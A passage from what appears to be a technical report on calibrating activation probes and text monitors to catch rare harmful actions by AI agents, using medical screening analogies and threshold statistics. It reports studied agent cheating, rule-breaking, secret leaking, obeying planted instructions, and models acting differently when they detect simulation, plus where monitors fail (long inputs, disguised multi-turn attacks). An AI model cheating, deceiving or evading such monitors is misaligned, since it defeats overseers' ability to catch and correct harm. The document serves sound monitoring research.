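*Uncertain value of electronic fetal monitoring in predicting cerebral palsy* (1996) drew on 155,636 children born in four California counties. It compared the fetal heart-rate recordings of children with moderate or severe cerebral palsy, all single births of at least 2,500 grams, with those of randomly chosen children. Two patterns were more common in the children with cerebral palsy: repeated late drops in heart rate and unusually low variability. Of the 78 affected children with recordings, 21 (27%) had at least one of these patterns. But only an estimated 0.19% of all babies with such patterns had cerebral palsy.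 The paper calls this a false-positive rate of 99.8%, which here means the share of babies with the patterns who did not have cerebral palsy, not the share of healthy babies who had the patterns.

Monitoring with low precision might still be worthwhile if early responses prevent enough harm. Researchers tested this in 13 randomised trials with more than 37,000 women, comparing continuous monitoring of the baby's heartbeat during labour with listening to it at intervals. *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* reports that continuous monitoring increased caesareans by 63% and deliveries with instruments by 15%.

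According to Skyscape's *Continuous Cardiotocography (Ctg) for Fetal Assessment during Labour*, monitoring halved the rate of seizures in newborns. It made no clear difference to deaths among babies (relative risk 0.85, 95% interval 0.59 to 1.23). The relative risk of cerebral palsy was 1.75 (interval 0.84 to 3.63), so the results are compatible with either a small reduction or a large increase.

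These trials measured the combined effect of the signal and the response to it, which studies of accuracy cannot do. This matters because once staff act on an alarm, they can't observe what would have happened otherwise. For example, the recent retrospective study *Long-term neurological health of the term offspring born via cesarean section* found that worrying heart-rate patterns leading to an emergency caesarean were not associated with later neurological illness. The alarms may have been false, or the surgery may have prevented the injury.

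The trial results have done little to change practice. *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice* reports that more than 85% of US labours are continuously monitored, and quotes a director of nursing who explained this as "the tradition". Developers would be wise to test whether a monitor helps before their staff come to depend on it.

### Sepsis alerts that followed the doctors

Hospitals also use software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records systems, offers a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk during a hospital stay. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis.

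Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but in Michigan it was 0.63. At the threshold tested, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%, which compares well with the suicide models partly because sepsis is common in hospitals. The likelihood ratio was only about 2, meaning that an alarm roughly doubled the odds of sepsis.

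Wong and colleagues also measured how often the alarm flagged sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics. It did so for 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, so it could have helped in at most 7% of cases, although its sensitivity was 33%.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using about 77,000 stays at the same hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 for only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected serious infection, the model did about as well as guessing. Its inputs include information about patients' care, so a high score could partly reflect what the doctors already suspected.

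Activation probes can fail in much the same way. The probe that Fayyazi and colleagues tested became accurate only after the agent's text had revealed the violation, and Raghav's next-call predictions for GPT-OSS added little to a simple check of whether the agent had opened the file with the secret. To measure what an affect-like signal adds, a developer should count only the harmful runs it catches that existing monitors miss, or those it flags early enough to allow a response that would otherwise come too late.

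### Polygraph screening

A polygraph records signs of bodily arousal, including sweating, breathing and blood pressure, while an examiner asks questions. Lying can cause arousal, but so can an honest person's fear of failing the test. A desperation score for AI agents has a similar problem, because it can rise both when a struggling agent is close to cheating and when it is failing honestly.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of the US National Research Council calculated what would happen if the government used a polygraph test with an AUROC of 0.90 on 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies.

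| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Precision | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 5% | 8 |

The committee concluded that the test was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. The committee's base rate of 0.1% is a hundred times that of the running example.

The stricter threshold makes precision ten times higher, but eight of the ten spies now pass the test. If a security office treats a pass as evidence of loyalty, it may watch them less closely than it would have without the test. Chan and colleagues similarly consider suicide scales potentially dangerous because a low score can falsely reassure staff. A developer who relaxes other checks on runs with low desperation scores would be taking the same risk. The obvious danger is missing destructive actions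 taken while positive emotion scores are high.

### When a weak prediction is still worth acting on

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that critics of suicide prediction give too much weight to low precision, which can't be judged without knowing what the prediction is for. A false alarm that leads to a friendly phone call does far less harm than one that leads to a locked ward. They also want models to report probabilities instead of sorting patients into high and low risk. OxSATS, a model Fazel helped develop for patients who have harmed themselves, does this. It had an AUROC of 0.77 and good calibration on new data.

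The strongest support for their view comes from an economic study of American primary care, which calculated how precise a model with a 5% false-positive rate would have to be for acting on its alarms to be cost-effective.

| Response to an alarm | Precision needed for suicide attempts | Precision needed for suicide deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and phone calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

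A precision of 0.07% means that about 1,400 people receive the calls for each one who would have died by suicide. The calls are still worthwhile by the study's criteria, because they cost little and a life is valuable. The monitor in the running example has a precision of 0.08%, so acting on its alarms would also be justified if the benefits were as large relative to the expense. However, developers can't reuse the study's threshold, because it depends on how much harm the response prevents, and nobody has measured this for a response to desperation scores.

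Spittal and colleagues accept that such programmes can be cost-effective in theory but object that they leave out most of the people who need help. In one large study of mental health patients, the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days, so more than half were among the other 95%. Many of these lower-scoring patients could also have benefited from the treatment. Spittal and colleagues would offer a proper assessment and effective aftercare to everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm. England's clinical guideline similarly tells staff not to use low, medium and high risk categories to decide who receives treatment.

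The disagreement is partly about money. A service that can afford to treat everyone has little need to predict who is at risk, but for one that can't, even a weak prediction may be better than choosing at random. Developers can often apply a safeguard to every run of an AI agent with little expense or disruption, such as requiring confirmation before it deletes a database. Prediction is most useful when a safeguard is too expensive or disruptive to use everywhere.

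There is also little evidence that acting on predictions saves lives. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite a modelling study in which a related tool, OxMIS, saved money and slightly improved health in English mental health services. But they knew of no study that had measured the effect of any suicide prediction model in practice, and they warn that frequent false alarms can tire staff into ignoring alerts.

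### What carries over to AI agents

Developers can raise precision by monitoring groups of runs where harm is more common. Suppose that 1% of the runs in the running example can change live systems, and that these 10,000 runs include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. If a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% checked only these runs, it would produce about 6 true alarms and 100 false ones a day. Its precision would be about 6%, compared with 0.08% on all runs. However, it would miss the other two harmful runs because they are outside the monitored group.

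The real gain may be smaller, because the signal can be less informative in the riskier group. Suicidal thoughts were less informative among psychiatric patients than among other people, but their precision was still far higher among the patients (3.9% compared with 0.3%). A developer who monitors only difficult tasks should expect a similar result, because more of the harmless runs on those tasks will also show desperation.

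Epic's results in Michigan are a good reason to test a monitor on tasks and users other than those it was built on. A developer also has to repeat the test, because clinical models can lose accuracy as patients and practices change.

Other difficulties in medicine may not apply to AI. Doctors see only one outcome for each patient, and treatment affects that outcome. A developer with a saved run can restart it repeatedly from the moment of an alarm, with and without an intervention. If 5 of 100 continuations end in serious harm, the risk at that moment was roughly 5%, even if the original run ended well. Anthropic used a version of this method to study destructive actions in coding sessions. It could settle the kind of question that the study of emergency caesareans left open. However, the continuations have to be realistic, and a model that detects that it is in a simulation may behave differently.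 Very small risks are also hard to measure this way. If the risk is one in 100,000, a hundred continuations will almost certainly show no harm.

Researchers can also put a model under pressure thousands of times to produce harmful runs for testing, which would be unethical with suicidal patients. This eases the shortage of cases that Fanshawe and Fazel describe, to the extent that staged harm resembles real harm.

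Finally, a probe can read a model's activations exactly and at every token, whereas psychiatrists depend on what patients tell them at occasional appointments. This removes measurement error and long gaps between assessments, but it doesn't make the signal a better predictor of harm. Fetal monitors also measure heart rate continuously and well, yet almost all of the warning patterns in the California study were false alarms for cerebral palsy.

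## Setting an alarm threshold and testing it

To use a signal as a monitor, a developer has to pick the score that raises an alarm. A threshold that looks good on runs the developer has already studied usually does worse on new ones. A trustworthy threshold needs separate data for each stage of the work, and enough harmless runs to show that false alarms are as rare as the developer claims.

### Three separate sets of runs

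The developer uses one set of runs to build the monitor, which includes choosing the layer, the direction, the averaging window and any weights. The developer then sets the threshold using a second set, which contains only harmless runs. Finally, the developer tests the monitor on a third set, which contains both harmless and harmful runs, and reports the error rates.

Choosing a direction and testing it on the same runs overstates how well it works. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues measured how well the rise in each of 62 directions separated Qwen's 48 cheating runs from its 48 honest ones. "Remorseful", "guilty" and "ashamed" had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74, close to task badness at 0.77. With so few runs, the top direction's score would be partly due to chance, so a developer who picked it would need new runs to measure how well it works.

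All attempts at the same task belong in the same set. If a developer spreads ten attempts at one bug fix across the sets, the test partly measures whether the monitor recognises that bug. Gao found this kind of overlap in a published dataset on refusals, where 207 of the 969 requests in the test set also appeared in the training set. When the test was limited to the 762 new requests, the best monitor's sensitivity fell only from 72% to 71%.

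To set the threshold, the developer takes the highest score from each harmless run. If the monitor measures rises in task badness, this score is the largest rise at any turn. The harmless runs should be about as long as real ones. The developer then sets the threshold at or near the highest of these scores, and the monitor raises an alarm only for scores above it.

The developer records the threshold and the definition of harm before looking at the test runs, and uses those runs once. Adjusting the threshold afterwards would turn the test set into another tuning set. Gao also kept broken and failed runs in the records instead of replacing them, which removes the temptation to rerun a test until the result is convenient.

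### How many harmless runs are enough

Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless runs. The risk is that these runs all happened to score low, so that the true false-positive rate is above the limit $\alpha$ that the developer wants to promise. For that to happen, every one of the $m$ scores must fall below the level that a share $\alpha$ of harmless runs exceeds. If the runs are independent, the chance of this is $(1-\alpha)^m$. For 95% confidence it can be at most 5%:

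$$(1-\alpha)^m \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

A limit of 5% requires at least 59 runs, because 58 just misses the requirement ($0.95^{58} = 0.051$) and 59 meets it ($0.95^{59} = 0.048$). The last column of the table applies each limit to the running example, which has 1,000,000 runs a day.

| False-positive rate to certify | Independent harmless runs needed | False alarms a day at that rate |
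|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10 |

It is a mistake to stop at the minimum. A threshold at the highest of 59 scores has an average false-positive rate of 1 in 60, or 1.7%, so it is usually much stricter than the promised 5% and misses harmful runs for no good reason. With more runs, the developer can certify the same limit using a lower score. The $r$-th highest score is acceptable if

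$$\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{m-k} \le 0.05$$

Suppose the five highest scores among 100 harmless runs are 9.1, 8.4, 8.2, 7.9 and 7.7. The developer could certify a false alarm rate of 5% with a threshold of 8.4, the second highest score, or 10% with a threshold of 7.7, the fifth highest. With 372 runs, the developer could set the threshold at the twelfth highest score and still certify 5%.

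A service with a million runs a day sees 30,000 harmless ones in under an hour, but the formula behind the table assumes that runs are independent. Attempts at the same task tend to score alike, so a thousand attempts at thirty tasks may provide little more information than thirty independent runs. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used only one or two tasks per model. Even if Qwen's 48 honest runs had all been independent, they would have been too few to certify a rate of 5%.

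Real traffic may also contain harm that nobody has noticed. In the running example, a sample of 30,000 runs has about a one in four chance of including a seriously harmful one. If that run has the highest score, the threshold ends up too high, and the monitor will miss others like it. Reviewers can guard against this by reading the few highest-scoring runs before the threshold is set. They should remove a run only if it is harmful, since removing harmless runs because they scored high would make the certified rate false.

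None of this measures sensitivity, which requires harmful runs, though far fewer of them. If a monitor catches all 14 independent harmful runs in a test, its sensitivity is at least 80% with the same 95% confidence, because a monitor with lower sensitivity would catch all 14 less than 5% of the time ($0.8^{14} = 0.044$). If it misses one, the test needs 22 harmful runs in total to support the same claim.

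### Gao's audit

Papers on activation probes often report only AUROC. In October 2026, Gao took four prediction tasks on which probes had high AUROCs and tried to turn each probe into an alarm with a certified threshold.

The first task was to recognise high-stakes requests from the user's text. The second was to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, before it had written anything. The third, the AgentDojo task described earlier, was to predict whether an agent, here running on Qwen2.5-7B, would carry out instructions planted in a tool's output. The fourth was to predict whether an agent using customer-management software through a browser would fail its task in ST-WebAgentBench.

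For each task, Gao compared a text reader, an activation probe and a combination of the two. For high-stakes requests the text reader used only the words, but for the other tasks it also used forecasts from a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each cell of the table gives the text reader's result first and the combination's second.

| Prediction | AUROC | Sensitivity at the 5% setting | Sensitivity at the 10% setting |
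|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 0.940 / 0.957 | 38% / 64% | 67% / 74% |
| Refusal | 0.899 / 0.935 | 61% / 72% | 74% / 78% |
| Agent follows planted instructions | 0.786 / 0.799 | 5% / 3% | 58% / 58% |
| Web task fails | 0.850 / 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao decided in advance that a usable alarm for this project should have a sensitivity of at least 80% at both settings, and no monitor reached that level. Another developer might accept a lower sensitivity. For rare harm, the false-positive rate is the more serious problem, because even a monitor that caught every harmful action at the 5% setting would raise 50,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

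The monitors fell short for different reasons. For high-stakes requests, Gao had only 69 harmless examples for calibration, so the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate had to be the highest score among them. In the test, the combined monitor flagged only 0.7% of harmless requests. The normal-distribution formula used earlier predicts a sensitivity of 78% at a false-positive rate of 5%, but about 48% at 0.7%. The monitor's actual sensitivity was 64%, which is better than the formula predicts at 0.7%. A larger calibration set would probably have allowed a lower threshold and caught more high-stakes requests.

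The refusal monitor had 372 examples, which is plenty for a 5% limit, but its scores overlapped too much. Some requests that the model went on to answer scored as high as many that it refused. At the 10% setting, the probe alone came close, with a sensitivity of 78%. A looser, uncertified threshold raised sensitivity to 81%, but it also flagged 11.4% of the requests that the model answered.

AgentDojo gave the worst results. Gao set the threshold using 100 harmless cases, each with several attempts at the same task, and tested it on 75 cases with a safe attempt and 38 with an unsafe one (31 cases had both). The probe with an AUROC of 0.92, which averaged activations over the whole request, caught none of the 38 at the 5% setting and 4 at the 10% setting. It caught so few despite its high AUROC partly because Gao computed the AUROC over individual attempts, whereas the threshold had to exceed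 the score of the highest-scoring safe attempt in nearly every case. The main probe, which read only the last token, caught 2 of the 38 at the 5% setting.

At the 10% setting, the main probe caught 20 of the 38 but raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%). The text reader and the combined monitor each raised them in 15 (20%). If the test cases had been like the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets evidently differed, although the model, software and benchmark were the same. Only the users' tasks had changed, so a certificate from one set of tasks may not hold for another.

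An overall false-positive rate can also hide differences between types of task. AgentDojo's tasks come from several simulated workplaces. At the 5% setting, both of the text reader's false alarms and all of its correct ones came from the Slack tasks. Its false-positive rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall, so people who use an agent mainly for Slack would get false alarms much more often than the overall rate suggests.

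For the web agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates. Capping the false-alarm rate at 10% requires 29 templates, and capping it at 5% requires 59, so Gao set no threshold. The test runs contained 2,237 browser actions, but actions within one template are too similar to count as independent. Reporting "no false alarms" would have been accurate but uninformative, because a monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm.

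Gao's exploratory work on refusals suggests that developers who choose a probe by AUROC can pick the wrong one. Training a probe to do well only at false-positive rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarms fell. A version trained for the 5% setting failed, with sensitivity dropping from 72% to 57%, so the method isn't dependable. Still, a developer who needs an alarm at a strict threshold should compare probes at that threshold.

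### A reader of the same text

An affect-like monitor has to earn its place against another language model that simply reads the agent's transcript. It starts with less of an advantage than one might think. A model computes its activations from the text in front of it, using fixed weights, so anyone with the same text and weights could compute them again. Gao puts this formally. If $O$ is all the text the model has processed, $A$ its activations and $Y$ the outcome, then

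$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

where $I$ is the information that $A$ provides about $Y$ to someone who already has $O$. A perfect reader of the text would do at least as well as any probe.

Probes can help because real readers of a transcript are imperfect. The model has already interpreted the long transcript, and a probe can use the result with almost no extra compute. In practice, a probe can also have extra information if the text monitor is given less of the context than the model was, such as when the system prompt or private reasoning is left out. And as models solve more problems without writing out their steps, those steps get harder to reconstruct from the text, even if it remains possible in principle.

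In Raghav's experiment where one agent pressed another for a secret, most of the probe's advantage over a commercial text monitor came from training on labelled examples. With a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught 82% of Qwen's leaking calls. The commercial monitor, which had no training on the task, caught 26% at a similar false-alarm rate. A simple classifier that only counted words, trained on the same labelled calls as the probe, had an AUROC of 0.96 against the probe's 0.98.

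Even at an alarm rate of 5% per call, stopping an agent at any alarm would have halted most harmless episodes. Adding a text monitor as a second check didn't solve this. The probe also flagged disclosures that the agent had permission to make.

Gao's results are mixed too. Adding activations raised sensitivity at the 5% setting by 26 percentage points for high-stakes requests, where the text reader was weakest, and by 11 points for refusals. On AgentDojo, the combined monitor caught one fewer case than the text reader. Chan (2025) found in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* that a linear probe on a model's reasoning predicted unsafe answers better than text-based methods did, even early in the reasoning.

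Text monitors also have trouble with struggling agents, because a failed run can look like a dishonest one. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) asks the monitor separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it manipulated the visible score. Only the second answer can raise a flag. The study counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes, and every test of a desperation monitor should do the same. Its pass mark allows false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures, which is far too many for a search for rare harm. The study also reports that a more capable language model was better at telling failure from manipulation, so a probe that beats current text monitors may do worse than later ones.

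### A count of failed attempts

A desperation score may rise simply because the agent keeps failing, and a program can count failures without looking at activations. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested such simple measures on customer-service agents that left tasks unfinished without reporting an error. In 660 runs, 596 of them failures, the number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.72.

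Their activation monitor reached an AUROC of 0.79. At each step, it measures how many standard deviations the activations are from their average in successful runs, and it keeps the largest distance in the run. Adjusting for transcript length lowered its AUROC to 0.68, so some of its apparent performance came from indirectly measuring how long the run was. In runs with no visible tool error, its AUROC was only 0.62.

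The activation monitor still did better than the text monitors in this study. A language model acting as a judge labelled 99% of the runs as failures, and its stated confidence ranked them slightly worse than chance. Another text method measured how unusual the transcript was. Its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when a different language model played the customer, while the activation monitor's stayed near 0.8. This stability is an advantage because a service can't control how its users write.

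Naagarajan and Streif also report precision, the share of alarms that are correct. With a false-positive rate of 10%, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% failed. They recommend using the monitor to decide which runs people should review first. The failures they consider are ordinary ones, thousands of times more common than the serious harm in the running example.

A fair test of an affect-like signal holds the number of failures fixed and checks whether higher scores still go with more misbehaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues did this with Gemma, and the weak link between its probe scores and rule-breaking remained. The analysis did not adjust for the length of the conversations without rejections, so length may explain part of the effect. The probes also beat a language model's frustration ratings, but this was a weak comparison because nobody had asked that model whether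 Gemma was about to break a rule.

For Qwen the evidence is indirect. Task badness hardly changed in honest runs that were failing at the same task, which suggests that the signal tracks more than the number of failures. However, the cheating runs may have failed more often in the turns before the cheat, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues report no comparison with a count of failed tests. That comparison would need only the saved transcripts. If the count flagged cheating as well as the signal did, a developer could use it instead of monitoring activations.

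### Probes at low false-positive rates

The most practical results so far come from Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes that detect users asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes Google now runs in its public service. These probes detect harmful requests rather than misbehaviour by the model, but the engineering problems are similar.

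Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They then tested it on different kinds of prompts from those in the validation data. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given the same prompts.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
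| Flags ordinary very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Flags harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 26% | 14% |
| Misses attacks disguised by another AI model | 42% | 21% |

The probe roughly matches the language model on several rows of the table at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. On short prompts its likelihood ratio is about 130, the best of any activation monitor discussed here. If it performed as well on harmful actions in the running example, about 0.13% of its alarms would be true. Its false-positive rate rises about tenfold, from 0.7% to 6.7%, when the harmless prompts resemble attacks. For a desperation monitor, the equivalent of these prompts is an agent that is failing at its task but behaving honestly. A test made up mostly of easy runs would hide the higher false-positive rate.

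Long inputs caused the worst failures. Some test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A simple probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the score. A version that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which kept both error rates low. Agent runs can also be very long, so a threshold set on short runs is unlikely to work for long ones.

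In *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) break misbehaviour such as deception, sabotage and self-preservation into 18 indicators, each a kind of thinking that might accompany it. They train a linear probe for each indicator on conversations written by an automated pipeline. On benchmarks unlike the training data, the probes had an AUROC of 0.935 and matched a strong language-model judge. In the abstract, they call the false-positive rate on harmless conversations low but give no number, so it is impossible to say how well the probes would detect rare harm.

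### Training on a handful of harmful examples

Kramár and colleagues could draw on many example attacks, but a developer looking for serious harm by an agent may have only three confirmed cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested what probes can learn from so few examples. Their two tasks were spotting spam emails and spotting dishonest answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave under pressure, such as agreeing with a boss about an incorrect date.

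The probes were trained on 1 to 10 positive examples and varying numbers of negative ones. Using every negative example (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) worked better than balancing the two groups, which discards nearly all of the harmless data. For the five best probes, it raised sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate by an average of 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on honesty. The average gain in AUROC was about 0.05 on both tasks, and it had almost disappeared by 50 to 150 positive examples.

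The gain did not fully carry over when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails. The extra negatives slightly improved AUROC but lowered sensitivity at the 1% setting by 3 points.

They also had a language model write extra positive examples based on the real ones. Doubling the number of examples this way raised sensitivity at the 1% setting by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the real examples. Using ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated text. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical. Generated examples of sabotage would be harder to check than generated spam, since few people know what real sabotage looks like.

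These results weaken the rule of thumb that a probe needs ten harmful cases for every weight it fits, but the rule may still hold for subtle misbehaviour. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples that the model could already answer correctly. Naagarajan and Streif's measure of distance from successful runs needs no harmful runs for training, and neither do emotion vectors, but both methods still need them for testing.

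The table shows what each study used as harmful cases, whether it tested an affect-like signal, and the lowest false-positive rate at which it reports results.

| Study | Harmful cases | Affect-like signal | Strictest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues | Cheating on staged tasks | Yes, including emotion vectors | None; AUROC only |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | Rule-breaking after staged rejections | Yes, frustration and desperation probes | None; odds only |
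| Raghav | Leaks in staged workplaces | No | 5% of calls |
| Gao | Planted instructions; the other three tasks don't involve harmful acts by a model | No | 5% of cases |
| Naagarajan and Streif | Ordinary failures on a benchmark | No | 10% of runs |
| Kramár and colleagues | Attack prompts from experts and generators | No | About 1% of prompts |
| Zhou and colleagues | Benchmarks and deliberately elicited misbehaviour | No | "Low", with no figure |
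| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Spam and dishonesty under pressure | No | 1% of examples |

None of these studies measures the sensitivity of an emotion vector, or of task badness, at a fixed low false-positive rate. A first test could be fairly small, starting with 299 honest runs on different hard tasks to certify a threshold at a 1% false-positive rate. It would then compare the signal with a strong text reader and a failure count on a fresh set of honest and cheating runs. Researchers could drop the signal at that point if it detected less cheating than the failure count at the 1% rate. If it detected more, they would still need to test it on the 30,000 harmless runs that a 0.01% limit requires.

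## Deciding what an alarm should trigger

An alarm prevents nothing until a person or a program responds to it, and every response to a harmless run costs something.

### When a response is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a run is harmful and $C$ the cost of responding to a harmless run. Let $B$ be the net benefit of responding to a harmful one, which is the harm prevented minus the expense of the response. Responding gains $B$ with probability $p$ and loses $C$ with probability $1-p$, so it pays when

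$$pB > (1-p)C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{C+B}$$

Suppose an operator puts the net benefit of stopping a serious harmful action at 10,000 dollars. The table applies the rule to three responses, with invented costs. The last column shows how strong the evidence must be in the running example, where the odds of harm start at 1 to 100,000.

| Response | Cost if the run is harmless | Respond if the probability of harm is above | Likelihood ratio needed |
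|---|---|---|---|
| Have a second model read the run | 1 dollar | 0.01% | 10 |
| Call a person | 50 dollars | 0.5% | 500 |
| Stop the run | 500 dollars | 4.8% | 5,000 |

The monitor in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 80, which is enough to justify a second reading but far too little to justify calling anyone. Task badness in Qwen, with an estimated likelihood ratio of about 10, would only just justify a second reading. One score therefore needs several thresholds, with the lowest sending a run to another model and the highest stopping it.

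The rule applies to the probability of harm at a particular score, not to the average over all alarms. A precision of 0.08% averages over runs that scored far above the threshold and runs that barely reached it, and the second group may not be worth reading. To place the thresholds correctly, an operator needs a calibrated probability of harm at each score.

The benefit of stopping an agent also varies between runs. If the agent could destroy a customer database worth a million dollars, the probability of harm needed to justify stopping it falls from 4.8% to 0.05%, so the monitor's alarm alone would be enough. By the same reasoning, phone calls were worthwhile at a precision of 0.07% in the suicide prevention study.

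### Adding a second reader

In the running example, the probe passes on 8 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day. Suppose a language model then reads each flagged run, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It keeps about 7 of the true alarms and 50 of the false ones, so precision rises from 0.08% to about 13%. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratios of the two stages multiply:

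$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 80 \times 180 = 0.144$$

Odds of 0.144 correspond to a probability of about 13%, which by the table's invented costs justifies stopping the run.

At $1 per run, the second reader costs about $10,000 a day. Without the probe, reading all the traffic would cost $1 million a day, catch 9 harmful runs instead of 7, and raise 5,000 false alarms. The probe saves money and also removes most of the harmless runs that the reader would have wrongly flagged.

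The multiplication is valid only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes. The reader's false-positive rate of 0.5% is an average over all harmless runs, but the reader checks only the ones the probe has already flagged. A desperation probe's false alarms would mostly be honest agents in trouble, which can look dishonest to a text reader too. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless questions about security. If the reader wrongly flagged 14% of the probe's false alarms, 1,400 would remain and precision would be 0.5%. In the worst case, the probe would flag all 5,000 harmless runs that the reader would wrongly flag, and precision would be 0.14%.

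The stages can also miss the same harmful runs. A second reader can't catch a run the probe didn't pass on, so the pair can't catch more than the probe's 80%. If the probe passes on only obvious failures, the reader's 90% may be easy to achieve and poor evidence that it can catch quiet sabotage.

A developer should therefore measure the second reader on runs that the first stage has flagged. For example, the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a two-stage classifier to decide whether a command may run without the user's approval. gu-log (2026) reports that the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the full pipeline wrongly flagged 0.4%. On 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the first stage missed about 7%. besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that the full pipeline missed 17%.

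The second stage thus removed about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the true ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 19, about a tenth of the 180 assumed above. In the running example, it would leave 7 true alarms and about 470 false ones. That is a precision of 1.5%, which is high enough to justify calling a person but not stopping the run. The comparison is rough, because the figures are for single commands and only 52 of the cases were harmful.

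### How published systems combine probes and readers

Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is the most fully described example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, in which a linear probe checked every exchange as the model wrote its reply. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task. The system then combined the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. It would have refused 0.05% of queries.

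The probe's rate of one flag per 18 exchanges is acceptable because each flag only triggers another check. The combined system costs about a fortieth as much as running a Haiku-sized classifier on every exchange. *Exstill* (2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that this kind of screening adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

Cunningham and colleagues also have some evidence on whether probes and text classifiers make the same mistakes. When they ranked attempted attacks by each classifier's score, the probe and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did. Averaging a probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers. These results suggest that a probe and a text classifier miss fewer of the same attacks, but because the comparison used attacks, it doesn't show whether they share false alarms.

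Google's arrangement has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one and flags prompts that score above the upper one without further checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. For rare harm by agents, the upper threshold is the risky part. In the running example, a probe's highest scores would need a likelihood ratio of 5,000 before it could stop runs on its own.

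McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues built probes to recognise conversations where a mistake could do real damage (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025). At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probes caught about 43% of these conversations, compared with 55% for a prompted 70-billion-parameter language model. Combining a probe with a prompted language model worked better than using either alone. In the combined system, the language model read the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, which were treated as the most uncertain. This makes sense when high-stakes cases are common, but when 10 runs in a million are harmful, the median run is almost certainly harmless, so it is better to have the language model read the runs with the highest scores.

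OpenAI put less weight on saving computation when it released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all of the model's tool use in external deployment, at "significant compute cost". This avoids missing harmful runs that a probe would wrongly clear. An affect-like signal used as a first stage would have to save enough money to make up for those misses, and none of these companies has described using one this way.

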